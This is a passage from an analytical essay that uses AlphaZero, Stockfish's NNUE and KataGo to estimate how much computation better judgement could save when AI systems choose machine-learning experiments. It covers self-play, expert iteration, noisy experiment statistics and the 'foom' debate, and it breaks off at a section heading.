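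Researchers still compare chess programs only by the number of positions they search. In *Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic*, Hamara, Hamerly and colleagues (2025) matched their program against Stockfish at equal search depth. At a depth of three, their program examined at most 40 positions per move, while Stockfish examined 137 on average. They conclude that better representations of the board can recover much of the strength that programs normally gain from a broad search. But their larger network has 41 million parameters and reads each board as a sequence of 77 symbols, so processing one position takes roughly three billion multiply-adds. Their program therefore did far more arithmetic than Stockfish at this depth, even though it examined fewer positions.

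Chess is an unusually hard test for learned evaluation because decades of work had given Stockfish an evaluation that was good and took very little computation. Go programmers had nothing comparable, which made possible savings like the factor of 15,000 from AlphaGo's value network. A learned evaluation can save a great deal of computation when the alternative requires a lot of it.

### The training bill

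AlphaZero learned chess by playing 44 million games against itself. According to Silver and colleagues, 5,000 first-generation TPUs produced these games in about nine hours. The machine AlphaZero used in matches had four such chips, so it would have needed about 11,250 hours, or 15 months, to produce them.

The published figures also allow an estimate of how many positions AlphaZero evaluated in training. The chips spent an average of 3.7 seconds on each game. At the reported 40 milliseconds per move, the average game lasted about 92 moves, counting both sides, which is a realistic length. With 800 simulations per move, AlphaZero evaluated about 3.2 trillion positions, which took about 5 × 10²¹ multiply-adds.

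Nearly all of this computation went into producing the games rather than learning from them. The network trained on 700,000 batches of 4,096 positions, or about 2.9 billion positions. Even if each position took three times as much arithmetic as an ordinary evaluation, to allow for adjusting the weights, learning accounted for less than 1% of the total.

To find when training pays for itself, suppose that a program without learned judgement spends c₀ on each game. A trained program spends T once on training and then c₁ on each game. After N games, the untrained program has spent N·c₀ and the trained one T + N·c₁. These are equal when

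N = T / (c₀ − c₁) = T / s

where s is the saving per game. With fewer games than N, training costs more than it saves.

The table applies the formula to long games in which Stockfish thinks for three hours and AlphaZero for a tenth of that.

| Resource | Training cost, T | Saving per game, s | Games to break even, N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions examined | 3.2 trillion | 650 billion | 5 |
| Machine time | 11,250 hours | 2.7 hours | about 4,200 |
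| Arithmetic | 5 × 10²¹ multiply-adds | none | never |

The figure for machine time holds only if an hour costs the same on both machines. If AlphaZero's machine cost twice as much per hour, training would pay for itself after about 9,400 games, and if it cost ten times as much, training would never pay for itself. The table also leaves out the cost of developing Stockfish, including years of programmers' work and the automatic tuning of its evaluation.

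It took only five match games for the reduction in positions searched to equal the number searched in training, because the training games were so quick. A match game in which AlphaZero used its full three hours took about 12,000 times as much chip time as a training game. If AlphaZero had played its match games at one second per move, with 40 moves a side, it would have needed about 1,350 of them to save as many positions as training had used.

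Including training also reduces the saving factor. If both programs had used their full three hours in all 1,000 games of the 2018 match, AlphaZero would have examined about 170 times fewer positions than Stockfish with training included, compared with 1,000 times fewer without it. The factor gets closer to 1,000 as AlphaZero plays more games.

### Exchanging training for search

The comparison with Stockfish involves two very different programs running on different kinds of chip. Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, made a cleaner comparison by training many programs of AlphaZero's design to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Some programs trained more and others searched more during play, so Jones could work out how much extra search made up for less training, and vice versa.

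Each tenfold increase in training computation let a program use about one-fifteenth as much computation during play and remain equally strong. This held until the program evaluated only one position per move, which left no search to cut. Jones measured computation instead of positions, so the program really does use less computation during play. At the same rate, cutting the computation for search a thousandfold would take about 350 times as much training computation.

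Jones was surprised that training and search could replace each other so easily, because search had seemed to need much less computation. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in the current position, while training has to improve the program's play in all the positions that might arise. Training is therefore an inefficient way to improve a single move, but it benefits every later game.

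The ratio also shows how to divide a budget between the two. Ten to the power of 1.18 is about 15, so a 1% increase in training computation reduces the computation for play by about 1.18%. Call the total for training T and the total for all future play P. The sum is smallest when the last bit added to T saves exactly as much in P, which happens at

T ≈ 1.18 P

Training should therefore take slightly more than half of all the computation that the program will ever use, so a program that will play millions of games should get far more training than one that will play ten.

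Developers can plan such budgets in advance because the gains from training are regular. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports Jones's finding that a program's Elo rating rises with the logarithm of its training computation, at the same rate on boards of different sizes. Each tenfold increase in training computation therefore adds about the same number of points.

AlphaZero's network may have been too small for its training time. In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022), Neumann and Gros studied programs of the same design that played Connect Four and Pentago. If their results carry over to chess, shogi and Go, AlphaZero would have been stronger with a network up to a hundred times larger and the same training time. They warn that the larger games may behave differently. They also point out that a small network takes less computation to run,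 which can be decisive when the program has limited time for each move.

A similar trade-off exists in language models. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, discusses models that reason at length before they answer. On some science and mathematics benchmarks, a model of similar size without this reasoning would have needed ten times as much training computation to do as well.

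### Stockfish with a small network

In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a learned evaluation that was fast enough for the program to keep searching tens of millions of positions a second. It is called NNUE, for "efficiently updatable neural network", and the idea came from computer shogi. The network's first layer adds up a set of trained numbers for each piece on its square. An ordinary move only takes a piece from one square to another, so the program can subtract one set of numbers and add another instead of recomputing the whole sum. The remaining layers are small, and the whole network runs well on ordinary processors.

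The network learned from millions of positions that searches of moderate depth had evaluated, so it learned to predict the result of such a search. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reports two tests against the hand-written evaluation, totalling 100,000 games, in which the network was ahead by 93 and 89 Elo points. After releasing the first full version with NNUE, Stockfish's developers expected it to win at least ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against its predecessor.

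Copeland's *Stockfish Absorbs NNUE, Claims 100 Elo Point Improvement* reports that the new Stockfish examined more than 50 million positions a second, about half as many as before. In the Falcon experiment by David and colleagues, four times as much thinking time added about 86 Elo points. If extra time helped Stockfish about as much, the claimed 100-point gain means that, on the same kind of chip, NNUE saved a factor of roughly four in computing time and eight in positions. The value of extra time varies between programs and with the length of the game, so the true factors could easily be half or double these, but they would still be far below 1,000.

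Later versions of Stockfish also vary how much computation they use for evaluation. In a forum discussion with Russo (2025), *Ryzen 9000 series for chess*, another member reported that Stockfish had reached peaks of 1.2 billion positions a second in an endgame, roughly ten times its usual speed. He explained that it uses a smaller network when one side is already winning. A crude evaluation is usually good enough in such positions, so a careful one adds less.

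Before NNUE, Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero were close rivals. Leela won the final of a Chess.com championship in 2020, as *Leela Chess Zero Beats Stockfish 106-94 In 13th Chess.com Computer Chess Championship* (2020) reports. The table, calculated from the results in Chessdom's *Stockfish claims its 19th TCEC title defeating Reckless in the Superfinal*, shows the 100-game finals that Stockfish won against Leela in the Top Chess Engine Championship.

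| Season | Dates | Stockfish | Leela |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | November 2018 to February 2019 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 18 | May to July 2020 | 53.5 | 46.5 |
| 19 | August to October 2020 | 54.5 | 45.5 |
| 20 | December 2020 to February 2021 | 53 | 47 |
| 21 | May to August 2021 | 56 | 44 |
| 23 | August to November 2022 | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| 24 | February to April 2023 | 52 | 48 |
| 25 | August to October 2023 | 52 | 48 |
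| 26 | May to June 2024 | 57 | 43 |
| 27 | October 2024 to January 2025 | 58.5 | 41.5 |
| 28 | June to September 2025 | 57.5 | 42.5 |

Stockfish has won every season from the eighteenth on. That season ended just before NNUE arrived, so the network did not start the winning run. Stockfish's margins have mostly been wider since NNUE arrived, though they have not grown steadily. In 2025 it beat Leela by 57.5% to 42.5%, almost exactly the margin by which AlphaZero had beaten Stockfish in 2018. The two matches used different openings, so the comparison is loose.

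In the season that ended in April 2026, Leela did not reach the final, where Stockfish beat a newer program called Reckless by 59 to 41. Leela had scored 50% against Stockfish in the preceding division, but Blass (*TCEC S29 Superfinal*, 2026) gives this result little weight because the two played so few games.

Leela did not lose these matches for lack of hardware. Since 2025 the championship has run Leela on eight RTX 5090 graphics cards and Stockfish on two 128-core processors, according to Chessdom's *Innovations in Top Chess Engine Championship Season 28* (2025). In *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, Schröder (2026) asked other chess programmers whether this favoured Stockfish. Jonathan Rosenthal replied that Leela's cards were rated at 4,600 watts in total and Stockfish's processors at 720, and that he could think of no measure that favoured Stockfish. Andrew Grant added that Chess.com's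 championship had kept the same machines for years, and that Leela had fallen from contending for first place to fifth in its rapid events. Several rivals had therefore improved more than Leela on fixed hardware.

Stockfish became the strongest chess program while searching far more positions than AlphaZero did. If examining an extra position takes almost no computation, a program can do better by searching many positions with a quick evaluation than by searching a few with an excellent one.

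### The saving that the research argument needs

In research, trying something out usually costs far more than it does in chess. To see how this changes the result, let r be the factor by which better judgement reduces the number of experiments. Let e be the computation that one experiment takes, and j the computation that an AI system spends on choosing it, including the time it spends on ideas that it rejects. If researchers now choose experiments without using computation, the saving in total computation, before counting training, is

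r / (1 + j/e)

Suppose an experiment takes 1,000 hours on a graphics processor and choosing it takes 10. Running a tenth as many experiments then cuts total computation by a factor of 9.9. If choosing an experiment took as much computation as running it, the total would still fall by a factor of five. AlphaZero, by contrast, used about a million times as much arithmetic per position as Stockfish, so searching a thousandth as many positions did not reduce its total arithmetic.

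AlphaZero's heavy use of arithmetic is therefore a weak objection to the research argument for large experiments, but a stronger one for small experiments. If a test run takes six minutes and an AI system uses an hour of the same processor to choose it, a tenfold reduction in runs leaves the laboratory slightly worse off, because 66 minutes of processor time replace 60. The laboratory would do better to use less computation choosing runs and do more of them, much as Stockfish uses less computation on each position and searches more positions.

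AlphaZero examined fewer positions but put more computation into each, so the number of positions alone doesn't show how much computation it saved. The same is true of the number of experiments. A laboratory that replaces a hundred small runs with one run a hundred times larger has cut its experiments a hundredfold but saved no computation. The argument therefore depends on a saving in experimental computation, meaning the total used across all experiments. A compute multiplier is this saving measured against a particular baseline, such as a human expert.

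The total must also include the computation used to acquire the judgement. If an AI system must run 9,000 experiments to learn judgement that reduces a finding from 20 experiments to two, it needs 500 findings to recoup that computation, assuming that all the experiments use the same amount. It would need fewer if it could learn from small experiments or from records of experiments that people have already run. AlphaZero limited its training computation by learning from quick games of chess, which have the same rules as long ones, but a result from a small model may not hold for a large one.

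## Self-play training as a model of research that improves itself

AlphaZero learned chess without a teacher by playing against itself, learning from the games, and then playing better games to learn from. An AI system that chooses experiments might improve in the same way, by learning from the results of its choices. If it did, the saving in experiments would keep growing. Self-play programs kept improving for a long time, but each further step in strength took more computation than the last. People, rather than the programs, improved the learning process itself.

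### Search as the teacher

AlphaZero's training is a form of expert iteration, in which search improves on a network's choices and the network then learns to imitate the search. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, introduced the method for the game of Hex, and DeepMind developed it independently for AlphaGo Zero. They call the network the apprentice and the search the expert. Each round has four steps:

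1. The apprentice plays games against itself, which supplies positions to study.
2. The expert searches from these positions, with the apprentice guiding it, and records how often it tried each move.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict those proportions.
4. The new apprentice guides the next searches, so the expert becomes stronger too.

In AlphaGo Zero the expert plays the games, and the network also learns to predict who won.

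Training on search results can improve the network because the search checks the network's initial move preferences. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) gives the example of a network that rates a move highly because it wins a pawn, until the search finds a dangerous reply. After training on such cases, the network is more likely to prefer the safer move before any search, and the next search can start from that improved preference.

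Anthony and colleagues began with a search that used no network and ran 10,000 simulations per move. A network trained to imitate it played about as well without searching, winning 87 of 162 games. When they used this network to guide the search, the guided version won 97% of games against the original. The guided version took twice as long per move, but that explains little of the difference, because with twice as many simulations, the original search won only 56% of games against its standard version.

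The speed of learning depends on how much better the expert is than the apprentice, which limits what the next apprentice can gain, and on how much of that difference the apprentice learns. In Hex, later networks playing without search comfortably beat earlier versions of the search. The final program won 59% of its games against MoHex, a former champion program, even when MoHex ran ten times as many simulations.

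Anthony and colleagues also compared two networks, one trained only on the moves the expert search chose and the other on how the search divided its effort among all the moves. Both predicted the chosen move about equally well, but the second was about 50 Elo points stronger because it had learned from the division of effort which moves were nearly tied and which were serious mistakes. An AI system learning to choose experiments would likewise benefit from knowing how close the rejected options came to being chosen.

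### When search fails to improve the network

A round helps only if the search makes better choices than the network would have made alone. Danihelka, Guez and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Improvement by Planning with Gumbel*, write the condition as

E[v(chosen move)] ≥ Σ π(a) · v(a)

Here v(a) is the true value of move a, and π(a) is the probability the network gives it. The left side is the average value of the move chosen after the search. The right side is the average value of the moves the network would play without the search. If the two sides are equal, the network has nothing to learn from the search.

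The paper gives a small example of how a reasonable search can break this condition. There are three moves with values of 0, 0 and 1, and the network gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Choosing moves according to these probabilities yields an average value of 0.2. A search that always examines the two most probable moves and chooses the better one never discovers the third, so its choice is worth 0, which is worse than playing without the search.

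Gumbel AlphaZero fixes this by drawing the candidates at random according to the network's probabilities, without drawing the same move twice. In the example, the two candidates include the third move about 49% of the time, so choosing the better candidate is worth about 0.49 on average. This method can't do worse on average than drawing a single move from the network's probabilities, because the first candidate is drawn in exactly that way. The full method also gives the network's probabilities some weight in the final choice, which helps when the measured values are uncertain.

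The difference matters most when simulations are scarce. On a small 9 × 9 Go board, DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero that also learns the rules, failed to learn with 16 or fewer simulations per move, while the Gumbel version learned reliably with two. On full-size Go with 400 simulations, MuZero already worked well, and the Gumbel version was at least as good.

A laboratory has many more ideas than it can test, so it resembles the program with two simulations. An AI system that ran only the experiments it rated highest would not get the evidence to correct a rating that was too low. It could avoid this by sometimes testing lower-rated ideas chosen at random. The guarantee also assumes that the program measures each candidate's value correctly, which a single noisy experiment may not do.

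The search results must also differ from the network's own predictions often enough for the network to learn from them. Braun built a controller that predicted which chess positions needed little search and cut the effort there. For the computation it used, its choices agreed better with those of a deep search. Yet programs trained this way ended up roughly 60 to 100 Elo points behind. One likely reason is that the shortest searches mostly repeated the network's existing predictions. An AI system that picked only experiments whose results it could predict would have the same problem. A large share of its experiments might succeed, and it might still learn very little.

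### How long the gains lasted

DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice, each time starting from random play. Silver and colleagues report that in the first run it played 4.9 million games in three days. After 36 hours it was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, which had trained for several months before beating the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. At the end of the run it beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to none.

The second run used a network twice as deep and lasted 40 days and 29 million games. It produced a program rated 5,185, compared with 3,739 for AlphaGo Lee and 4,858 for AlphaGo Master. Master used the same basic method but also learned from human games, and AlphaGo Zero beat it by 89 games to 11. Training still helped after the third day, although an unknown part of the gain came from the larger network.

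AlphaZero's progress slowed sooner. Silver and colleagues (2017) report that it overtook Stockfish after 300,000 of its 700,000 training steps. After the remaining 400,000 steps, it was only about 100 Elo points ahead, judging by the first match between them. This somewhat understates the later improvement, because draws are common in strong chess and compress the ratings.

*Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* attributes such flat stretches partly to small networks. Neumann and Gros found that the best use of a fixed budget is to train a larger network and end training well before it stops improving. Larger networks also learned more from the same number of games. In Connect Four and Pentago, playing strength grew as the 0.55 power of training computation, so a tenfold increase in computation adds about 220 Elo points, enough to score 78% against the program with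 less training. This pattern held until the programs played almost perfectly.

So more training improved play at every level short of perfect. But each further gain of 220 points took ten times as much computation as the one before.

*AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* reports that Oware and checkers programs improved with network size up to a point and then became worse. Other Oware programs trained with different settings were stronger, so the ones that became worse had not reached perfect play. Neumann and Gros propose an explanation based on the finding that networks learn best the positions that occur most often in training. Games of Oware and checkers tend to converge on a small set of endings, so strategically unimportant late positions occur very often. The larger networks became better at these positions and worse at the important early ones.

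A research system that learned from its own experiments could develop the same bias. It would become good at judging the kinds of experiment it ran most often, probably small ones, but might neglect the rare large runs, where a mistake wastes the most computation.

A program trained by self-play can also have weaknesses that playing itself never exposes. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents trained to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. These opponents won by exploiting errors that KataGo's self-play training had not removed.

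### Getting more from each game

KataGo is also the clearest example of a learning process that needs less computation. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes training it on about 27 graphics processors for 19 days, or 1.4 processor-years. KataGo became stronger than ELF OpenGo, Facebook's reproduction of AlphaZero, which had taken about 74 processor-years on the same type of chip, or roughly fifty times as much computation.

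Much of the saving came from getting more information out of each game. AlphaZero's training provides information about good moves at every turn, but only one noisy result per game. Wu therefore had KataGo search only briefly on about three-quarters of its turns, so that it finished more games. KataGo learned move choices only from the remaining turns, where it searched fully.

KataGo also learned to predict the final score and which player would own each point on the board. If a program loses because it misjudged one corner, the ownership of each point helps locate the error, which the result alone cannot do. Researchers can do something similar by recording how a new training method affects many separate skills as well as the overall score.

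KataGo's developers increased the computation they used for training and got a stronger program. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* reports that later networks took more than 15,000 processor-days to train, about thirty times the 513 used for the original run.

Some of the saving did not carry over to chess. Braun tried mixing quick and full searches there and gave it up. Chess games are shorter than Go games, so a shortage of finished games was less of a problem. The quick searches used 43% of the search effort, but their positions did not serve as main training examples.

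Using other methods to save computation, Braun trained a chess program from scratch in two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics processors. The program played 3.25 million games and ran about 100 billion simulations, roughly a thirtieth of the number estimated above for AlphaZero. Its rating was 1,658 without search and 3,251 with 100,000 simulations per move. These ratings come from matches against Stockfish limited to at most 200,000 positions per move, a number it normally examines in a fraction of a second, so Braun's program is not equal to AlphaZero. Still, it shows that a self-play loop can now produce very strong chess with little hardware.

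Braun tried to save computation with a rule for stopping searches early. The rule removed about 14% of the search but shortened each training cycle by only 3%, because most of the removed search had been running at the same time as training. Similarly, needing fewer experiments speeds up a laboratory only to the extent that people are waiting for experiments.

### A model of improving judgement

In a research version of the loop, an AI system would choose experiments, run them, learn from the outcomes and choose again. Whether this compounds depends on how much each round of outcomes improves its judgement. Let q be the quality of that judgement, measured as a saving factor, so that a system with q = 2 needs half as much experimental computation per finding as it did at the start. A simple model is

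qₜ₊₁ = qₜ + a·qₜᵏ − d·qₜ

- **a·qₜᵏ** is the gain from new outcomes. The number a sets its size, and k sets how strongly it depends on the judgement the system already has.
- **d·qₜ** is the loss as the field moves on and old lessons stop applying.

The model is an illustration, not based on data. Suppose a = 0.3, d = 0.1 and q starts at 1. If k = 1, a system with twice the judgement learns twice as much per round, and q grows by 20% each round. If k = 0, the system gains 0.3 per round however good it is, while the loss grows with q, so q levels off at a/d = 3.

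| Round | Compounds (k = 1) | Levels off (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 1.44 | 1.38 |
| 5 | 2.49 | 1.82 |
| 10 | 6.19 | 2.30 |
| 20 | 38.3 | 2.76 |

The two cases are identical after one round and hardly differ after two. A laboratory that saw its AI system improve by 20% and then by nearly as much again could not tell which case it was in.

When k is between 0 and 1, q levels off at (a/d)^(1/(1 − k)). This ceiling depends strongly on k. If a/d is 3, for example, the ceiling is 9 when k = 0.5 and 243 when k = 0.8.

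Jones's experiments with Hex allow a rough estimate of k for a game. The saving during play grew as the 1.18 power of training computation, so if every round uses the same amount of training computation, the gain per round grows only as about q to the power 0.15. Putting k = 0.15 into the example gives a ceiling of about 3.6. In Hex itself, d is zero because the rules never change, and the saving kept growing until there was no search left to cut. But it grew roughly in proportion to the total training, rather than by a fixed percentage each round.

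Even when improvements compound, the reduction in experiments has a limit. In the earlier example, where one idea in twenty would succeed, the system in the table would reach the maximum twentyfold reduction by the seventeenth round. It could reduce them further only if better ideas became available or if findings depended on long chains of choices.

A system that learns once from old records and then stops gives a one-time saving. If it makes experiments five times as productive, the laboratory gets five times as many findings from the same computation every year, but the pace does not increase further. A system that keeps learning from new experiments gives a growing saving, perhaps up to a ceiling. For the saving to lead to further growth beyond that, the laboratory would have to use its findings to improve the learning process, for instance through a better way to train the system that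 chooses the experiments. In the model, a itself would then rise.

In game-playing AI, people made these improvements. Silver and colleagues tested two changes in network design by training different networks on the same set of games, and each change added about 600 Elo points. Wu achieved the fiftyfold saving in KataGo's training, and Danihelka and colleagues found how a program could learn from two simulations per move. AlphaGo Zero improved its play but could not change its own design. These improvements were all findings in machine learning, so an AI system that could make them could use them to improve its own design and training, a kind of feedback that the game programs lacked.

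### The argument over AlphaGo Zero in 2017

AlphaGo Zero revived a dispute between Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and the economist Robin Hanson. In 2008 they debated whether a single AI project could improve so quickly that it left the rest of the world behind, which they called "foom". Hanson thought progress would depend on large stores of knowledge and many specialised parts, which no single project could build quickly.

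In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky counted AlphaGo Zero as evidence for his side of the debate with Hanson. The program discarded all the knowledge of Go that people had accumulated over centuries and became stronger, and its design was simpler than earlier versions. He conceded that Go is a closed system in which a program can learn by playing itself, and that Hanson could still argue that the real world contains many facts that are slow to learn. But he noted that people also had everything they needed to learn Go, and they took far longer than AlphaGo Zero's three days.

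Hanson replied in *What Evidence Is AlphaGo Zero Re AGI Complexity?* (2017) that computer science has always produced simple, general tools that outperform people at particular tasks, such as sorting lists. He considered AlphaGo Zero an impressive addition to these tools. But he argued that most practical problems require complicated combinations of many tools, and he saw no reason to think that AlphaGo Zero was the last, or nearly the last, tool that general intelligence would need.

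One experiment supports Yudkowsky's point about human knowledge. DeepMind trained a second network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to imitate expert players. It started out stronger than AlphaGo Zero and remained better at predicting human moves, but AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself, was beating it within 24 hours. The experiment does not answer Hanson's objection about how far success in Go carries over to other work. If judgement about experiments is a collection of separate skills, a loop that improves one of them may do little for the rest.

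In *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano described AlphaGo Zero as an example of a general procedure. A system starts with a fast but weak decision-maker, calls on it many times to reach a better decision, and trains it to reach that decision directly. In Go, the repeated calls form a tree search. In other tasks, they might break a question into parts and answer each one. Christiano hoped to use this procedure to make AI systems more capable while keeping their aims acceptable to people, so his article was not a forecast of fast progress.

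Christiano's version is closer to research than self-play is because it doesn't require a game. It still works only if many calls produce a better decision than a single call. In Go, the rules determine who won, and that result corrects errors in the network's own evaluations. An AI system that thinks longer about which experiment to run has no such check until someone runs the experiment.

### The comparison with language models

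Modern Descartes' *From GnuGo to AlphaGo Zero* (2025), an essay by a programmer who reproduced AlphaGo Zero, treats the history of Go programs as a guide to other hard problems, including agents built on language models. In its account, DeepMind's researchers carried out one cycle of improving the networks and the search by hand for the original AlphaGo, completed several more for AlphaGo Master, and then automated the process for AlphaGo Zero.

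The essay warns against starting with full automation. In retrospect, its author was most surprised by how much work went into tools for finding out when and why the system was broken. The system had errors in how it scored the end of games, shuffled the training data and added random noise. A research loop would have many more places for such errors, and a faulty score could train the system to prefer bad experiments.

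Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, argued in 2025 that language models showed no sign of following AlphaGo's path to abilities far beyond any person's. The AI systems that had exceeded people by the widest margin had trained in environments that contained nothing but their one task. AI research has no such closed environment, and most of it has no simple test of success. Lambert accepted that some parts do, such as reducing a model's prediction error or processing more text per second, but did not think these parts limited progress. In his own work on the model Tülu 3, a small set of examples meant to teach it to follow instructions also improved its mathematics. He called this a lucky find that nobody could have reached by steadily improving a score.

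A reader who expects very fast progress commented on the article that *AI 2027* does not rely only on faster coding and simple scores. The scenario assumes that AI systems will become better than people at all of AI research, including the messy parts. The disagreement is therefore about whether, and how soon, AI can learn those parts.

Lambert's statement is out of date for mathematics. During 2026, AI systems proved famous conjectures that people had failed to settle for decades. These results contradict his reading of the trend, but they fit his explanation of what made AlphaGo possible. A program can check a formal proof as reliably as it can score a game of Go, and Lambert found that AI research lacks this kind of reliable check.

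They are weaker evidence about choosing experiments, where no program can check the choice in advance. Choosing experiments was the weak point of the Claude models that Jang used in spring 2026. AI systems have since become better at it, but that alone does not show that they are learning from the outcomes of their own experiments the way AlphaZero learned from its games, because stronger general training could produce the same improvement.

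## Exact, cheap game rules against costly, noisy experiments

AlphaZero could learn from 44 million games because a computer can play a game in seconds and the rules determine exactly who won. A machine-learning experiment can occupy several processors for days, and repeating it gives a slightly different result. An AI system therefore gets far fewer results to learn from than a game program does, and each result is less reliable. This makes good judgement about experiments harder to acquire, but no less valuable to a laboratory that has it.

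### The two settings compared

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates the computation used to develop 36 improvements that two open language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, rely on. One of them is the transformer. The experiments in the paper that introduced it took about 4 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations. Even at their full rated speed, the eight graphics processors used would need more than five days to perform them. AlphaZero could evaluate about 13 billion chess positions with the same number of operations.

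| | Chess and Go | Machine-learning research |
|---|---|---|
| Time for one trial | Under a microsecond on one core for Stockfish, about 17 microseconds for AlphaZero | Hours to weeks on one or many graphics processors |
| Accuracy of the result | The rules give the next position and the winner exactly | Repeated runs give different results |
| Outcomes to learn from | 44 million finished games for AlphaZero | About 250 projects like the transformer's, for the same computation |
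| Stability | The rules never change | Methods, data and model sizes keep changing |
| Cheap trials | A quick game has the same rules as a slow one | A small model may behave differently from a large one |
| Measure of success | Win, draw or loss | Prediction error and test scores, which stand in for usefulness |

The published record also favours successes. Barnett's catalogue contains only ideas that worked, and the papers behind them leave out many failed attempts. A system learning to tell good ideas from bad needs examples of both, so a laboratory's private logs may be more useful than the published literature.

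Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that AI companies have plenty of writing about most kinds of work but no record of anyone doing it. Training a language model on such writing is like training AlphaZero on chess commentary instead of games. Reed makes an exception for programming, where the text is the work. Experiment code and logs probably fall under the same exception, while published papers are closer to commentary.

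Reed also doubts that test scores can replace real success. Maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-bench, a test of fixing faults in real software. This objection is weaker for pretraining research, where the aim is to reduce prediction error itself, than for work meant to make a model useful to people.

People acquire good judgement from far fewer outcomes than AlphaZero did. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021) point out in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* that a professional player plays about five games a day, and would need 11,500 years to play the 21 million games they say AlphaZero trained on. At that rate, a player completes fewer than 40,000 games in a twenty-year career. Human researchers acquire their judgement from even fewer outcomes.

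### How many runs it takes to compare two methods

Two runs of the same training code differ because each starts from different random weights and sees the data in a different order. A number called the seed controls these random choices. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured the effect by training a 300-million-parameter model five times. The standard deviation of the loss, or prediction error, was 0.008, which is roughly how far a typical run fell from the average.

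Suppose a laboratory wants to know whether a new method beats the old one. Let σ be the standard deviation between runs, Δ the true difference between the methods, and n the number of runs of each. Averaging n runs reduces the variance from σ² to σ²/n. The difference between two such averages has twice that variance, so its standard deviation is σ√(2/n). For a reliable comparison, Δ must be z₁ + z₂ times as large as this, which gives

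n ≈ 2(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/Δ²

Here z₁ sets the false-alarm rate, which is the chance of finding a difference that doesn't exist, and z₂ sets the power, which is the chance of detecting a real one. The usual choices are 5% (z₁ = 1.96) and 80% (z₂ = 0.84), which give n ≈ 15.7 σ²/Δ².

| True difference, relative to σ | Difference in loss for the 300-million-parameter model | Runs of each method |
|---|---|---|
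| Twice as large | 0.016 | 4 |
| Equal | 0.008 | 16 |
| Half as large | 0.004 | 63 |
| A third as large | 0.0027 | 141 |
| A tenth as large | 0.0008 | about 1,570 |

The number of runs needed grows with the square of σ/Δ, so small improvements take many runs to confirm. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a self-published book on training language models by reinforcement learning, applies the formula to a standard deviation (σ) of five percentage points. Confirming a gain (Δ) of five points takes 16 runs of each method, and a gain of two points takes almost 100. In one of Verma's experiments, a change in number format cut the standard deviation to about a third, which reduced the runs needed from 56 to about seven.

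In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) ran two identical programs only five times each on a simulated running task, and a standard test found a significant difference between them (p = 0.031). They also warn that five trial runs may underestimate the standard deviation so badly that a researcher plans seven runs of each method when 17 are needed.

Researchers who train large models rarely repeat their runs. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) cites two studies of models with one to eight billion parameters that used a single run per method, and *Signal and Noise* (2025) calls the variation between seeds too expensive to estimate at large scale. Many papers report only the uncertainty from using a limited number of test questions. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) puts this uncertainty at 3.4 percentage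 points for its 1,000-question test and reports about twice as much variation between training runs.

### What paired runs and a good prior save

Researchers can reduce the number of runs by pairing them. They give both methods the same seed and data order, and look only at the difference within each pair. Much of the luck then affects both runs equally and cancels out. If ρ is the correlation between the two results in a pair, the number of pairs needed is

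n ≈ 2(1 − ρ)(z₁ + z₂)²σ²/Δ²

A correlation of 0.9 therefore cuts the number of runs tenfold.

*Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested whether a model with three billion parameters does better if it first trains on artificial sequences of brackets. With three seeds, the ordinary model averaged 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 across a set of tests, and training on brackets first added 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points. Pairing the runs by seed cut the variance of the measured gain to about a seventh of what unpaired runs would give, though three seeds allow only a rough estimate. Pairing did not help on a test of grammar, where the effect ranged from a loss of 0.3 points to a gain of 0.9.

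Good judgement also reduces the evidence needed, because a laboratory that already expects an idea to work needs less convincing. Suppose an idea either does nothing or improves the result by Δ, and the laboratory will adopt it once it is 95% sure, which means odds of 19 to 1. If one such idea in twenty works, the odds start at 1 to 19, so the experiments must raise them by a factor of 361. If half of them work, the experiments need to raise them by a factor of only 19. Call this factor R. When the idea does work, the average evidence reaches R after about

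n ≈ 4(σ²/Δ²) ln R

runs of each method. For a difference equal to σ, this is 24 runs in the first case and 12 in the second.

As in the earlier example, raising the hit rate (the share of proposed experiments that would succeed) from one in twenty to one in two cuts the number of ideas tested tenfold. If the higher hit rate also halves the runs needed per idea, the total number of runs falls twentyfold. Better judgement can therefore reduce runs by a larger factor when results are noisy. This works only if the system's confidence is justified, since an overconfident system would adopt ideas that do nothing.

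Noise matters less for learning judgement than for confirming a particular finding. AlphaZero learned from a single noisy result per game, and the errors averaged out over millions of games. A research system could learn more from one run of each of sixteen ideas than from sixteen runs of one idea. It would still have far fewer results to average over than AlphaZero.

### When small models mislead

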